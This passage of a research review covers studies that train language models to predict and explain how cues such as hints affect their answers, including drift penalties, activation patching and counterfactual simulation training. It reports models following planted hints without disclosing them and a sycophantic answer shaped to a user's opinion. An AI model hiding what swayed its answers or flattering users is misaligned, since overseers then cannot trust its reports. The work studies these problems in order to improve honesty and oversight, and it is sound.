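| | Answer with "Hint: A" | Answer without it | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | Would change to B |
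| Trained model | B | B | Would not change from B |

Training made the model stop following this hint. The explanation labels still described the original model, which followed it. Yet the trained model's explanation, that its answer would not change, was true of its current behaviour.

### Where old and current behaviour differ

The researchers trained separate models on two other tasks. In one, the model judged people's conduct in stories from a Reddit forum, and the cue was an instruction that framed the story. In the other, the model answered or refused requests, and the cue described the user, for instance as a sex-education teacher. The table covers only new cases in which the old and current behaviour called for different explanations.

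| Task | Explanations that matched current behaviour |
|---|---|
| Questions with hints | 79% |
| Judgements of conduct | 82% |
| Refusals | 63% |

Refusals were harder partly because the model had to predict a property of a whole written response. Removing the cue also led to a refusal so rarely that the model never learned to predict one.

Across all the hint questions, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. These figures imply that the two behaviours required different explanations on roughly one question in seven. Before training, with a few examples in the prompt, the model got between 14% and 18% right on the three tasks.

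Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the model's explanations matched its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. The model had also drifted much further. Late in training, its answers to the hint questions with and without the hint both matched the original model's about 54% of the time, compared with 86% with the penalty.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that reports its behaviour learns to reuse the part that produces that behaviour. A model could do this by working out its answer with and without the hint and comparing the two. While the model's behaviour stays close to the labels, this procedure gets most of the labels right, so training should favour it. The procedure's results will change whenever the behaviour does. If the behaviour drifts far from the labels, the procedure gets many of them wrong, and training should favour imitating the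 original model instead.

The researchers also tested whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to predict, by training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on explanations of that behaviour. The copy explained the behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the trained model's 88%. The main result also held on the hint task in four other models, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

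### New answers without explanations

The changes in behaviour so far were unintended effects of explanation training. Guo and colleagues next added new behaviour deliberately, using questions about things that do not exist, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. One question asks which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and the designated answer is "Tilmare-zi".

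The researchers used bare-choice training on these questions, giving the model answers without explanations. In the same run, they kept training it to explain its answers to the ordinary hint questions, and applied the drift penalty only to that explanation training. They then added hints to the nonsense questions and asked how the model's answer would change without the hints.

| Nonsense questions | Trained on the answer? | Trained on an explanation? | Explanations correct |
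|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Yes | No | 90.5% |
| New | No | No | 79.8% |

A model given the same explanation training but without the nonsense questions predicted these explanations no better than chance. So training on the new answers changed what a model said about itself, even though no training example explained those answers.

However, the 90.5% may not reflect any access to how the model decides. The model had learned "Tilmare-zi" as the right answer, so when asked what it would answer without a hint, it could recall that fact and assume that it would answer correctly. This would still be useful to a user.

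Recall can't explain the 79.8%, because the new questions have no right answers and nobody had taught the model any. The model followed the hint when there was one, and otherwise spread its answers almost evenly over the four letters. The researchers chose each hint at random, so about a quarter of the time it matched the answer the model would have given anyway, and removing it changed nothing. In the other cases, a correct explanation had to name the letter the model would have picked without the hint.

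Always predicting that the answer will change would therefore be right about 75% of the time, but guessing the new letter would usually fail. The original model, given a few examples, named the right letter only 23.8% of the time and tended to repeat the hint. The trained model could not have reached 79.8% if it had picked a new random letter each time it answered. Its answers must have been arbitrary but fairly stable for each question, and it could report them.

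This model had to predict its answer to a prompt with one feature removed, unlike the models in *Looking Inward*. But on the new questions the hint worked the same way every time, so the model needed to work out its answer without the hint but hardly needed to detect whether the hint had influenced it.

The nonsense questions also taught the model new answers rather than a new basis for choosing. A closer test would be to train a model on the bare choices from the hypothetical lending case while also training it to explain the effects of other cues, then ask it whether its choice would change if the two applicants had lived at their addresses equally long. Guo and colleagues did not run a test like this.

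### Four kinds of ordinary training data

Developers usually fine-tune models on conversations and documents rather than invented quiz questions, so Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with four datasets of conversations or documents. They again added the datasets to the explanation training but included no explanations of the datasets' effects.

| What the model learned to explain | Added training data |
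|---|---|
| Effects of hints | Real conversations between users and chatbots |
| Effects of hints | Conversations rewritten to be warmer, which tends to make models more sycophantic |
| Refusals | General web text |
| Refusals | Harmful requests with blunt refusals |

In every case, the model's behaviour came to differ from that of both the original model and a copy trained only on explanations. The model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, and they described its current behaviour better than the copy's explanations did. Their accuracy therefore did not come only from cases where the behaviour had stayed the same.

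The rewritten conversations are the most relevant to someone checking a model, because a developer might not notice a side effect such as greater sycophancy. However, none of the four datasets consists of bare choices. The explanation training also ran throughout, so the experiments do not show whether a model that had finished this training would update its explanations if another company fine-tuned it later. Binder and colleagues did retrain a model after it had learned to predict its own behaviour, and its predictions updated only partly.

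The training also reduced general ability somewhat. The model trained on refusals and web text scored about 5 percentage points lower on school maths problems and 6.7 points lower on a test of truthfulness, while the scores of the model trained on hints and real conversations changed much less.

### How closely the labels must match behaviour

Guo and colleagues hypothesise that the explanation labels must stay close to the model's current behaviour as it trains. To test this on the hint task, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. When the share was 0.7 or more, the model explained its current behaviour more accurately than its original behaviour. At 0.6 or less, accuracy on both collapsed. The model's behaviour matched the original about half the time at every setting, so staying close to the original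 model was not essential.

The 0.7 figure depends on the training settings. The researchers ran this test at five times their usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate.

A second test replaced Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, while the penalty still held Qwen's behaviour near its starting point. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples. Even when all the labels came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than they matched Llama's behaviour or the original Qwen's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. An agreement of 53% is well below 0.7, so 0.7 can't be a general threshold. The lower learning rate may explain the difference, or Llama's labels may do less harm than random errors because they follow a consistent pattern.

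The learning-rate sweep counts against the hypothesis. At higher rates, the model drifted further from its original behaviour, and so from the labels, which should have weakened the effect. Instead, the gap between the two kinds of accuracy widened. Both fell, but accuracy about the original behaviour fell faster. At the lowest rate there was no gap. Guo and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that large training steps may make explanations rely more on the processes the model already uses to answer. In their ICML abstract, they state that the effect occurs "only when" labels stay sufficiently similar to behaviour, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

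The advantage for current behaviour also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, appearing only at rank 96 and above. At rank 80 and below, the model explained its original behaviour at least as well as its current behaviour. The smaller adapters also changed the model's behaviour, so too little change in behaviour cannot fully explain this result. Rank-1 adapters were enough for models to report their own risk-taking, but here the model has to report how a cue affects each separate answer rather than one general tendency.

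### Evidence from inside the model

If the model's reports reuse the process that produces its answers, changing that process should change both. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They paired questions that had the same hint but different explanations: removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question and not to the other. They copied activations between the two at one layer and token at a time, first while the model was answering and then while it was explaining. They measured each copy's effect as

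effect = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target)

where ℓ is the model's raw output score, the source is the run that supplies the activations and the target is the run that receives them. An effect of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source's output.

Copying tended to change the explanation in the same places where it changed the answer. Across all the places tested, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 for the one trained without it and about 0.20 for the original model.

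This is good evidence of shared processing, but it concerns the answer the model gives with the hint, while the explanation has to name the answer the model would give without it. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the answer without the hint, the effects were smaller, and they correlated with the effects on explanations in only one of the two copying directions. The researchers don't know why the directions differ, and they note that this version of the test is noisier.

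### From fixed predictions to open reasons

Each model in the study learned one narrow task and gave its explanations in a fixed format. As in the Macbeth experiment, the question named the factor of interest, so the model could not leave that factor out of its explanation and did not have to identify which part of the prompt mattered.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead trained models to disclose influences in the reasoning they write before answering. They added cues to two-option questions, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning and predicted what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrote the reasoning to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator succeed. The loss was

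L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺|x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻|x) + ε)

Here r⁺ is reasoning that led the simulator to the right prediction, r⁻ is reasoning that led it to the wrong one, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the answers that followed. The small number ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The weight R is larger when the reasoning determined whether the prediction was right.

In one example, a woman has eaten the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user asks whether this was morally unacceptable, adding that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, called the act minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that it would ordinarily answer yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered no. The model was just as sycophantic as before, but it now gave the user's opinion as the reason for its answer.

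On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the cue-influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. On MMLU, a combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points. But this training included written examples of the admission, so it does not show what a model would disclose after training on choices alone.

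The improvement was much smaller when Hase and Potts replaced the planted cues with varied, related questions. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on one kind of question did not help with the other. Training also helped less with cues against an option. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score on those cues rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

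One of Hase and Potts's additional experiments suggests why open reasons are harder. They moved the cue from the question the model was answering to the related question that the simulator had to predict, so the model had no indication of which cue to discuss. They suggest that a model cannot explain the right feature without information about which features its explanation will have to cover. A model trained on bare choices may have the same problem, because nothing in a loan application marks time at address as the feature to disclose.

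Hase and Potts's method can also change the behaviour it is meant to explain. Examples in which a cue swayed the answer carry extra weight, so training rewards the model for being swayed as well as for admitting it. Hase and Potts chose the weights to limit this effect, whereas Guo and colleagues penalised drift directly.

### Later work

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated Guo and colleagues' result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) count that study among the work closest to their own. However, they consider tests with planted hints narrow, because each test involves one known cue and one predefined behaviour. They instead had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26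 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

Models that learned to predict the effects of such edits also became better at predicting the effects of hints, which their training had not targeted. Training them to write open-ended explanations of the same behaviours gave weaker, mixed results. This again suggests that models that can answer accurately about a named factor do not readily give accurate reasons.

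Researchers also disagree about whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. Guo, Li and Andreas had earlier worked on *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which proposes that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than other models with the same training. Karvonen's team found no such advantage in predicting the effects of prompt edits. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did.

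*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. Its researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had changed an opinion to please the user. They also kept its ordinary behaviour close to the original model's, as Guo and colleagues had. Qwen reached an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen reached 0.684 and 0.647. But another model scored 0.828 just by reading the conversations, without this training. The two larger models may therefore have been poorly suited to the task, so their low scores are weak evidence that Qwen was using information unavailable to the other models.
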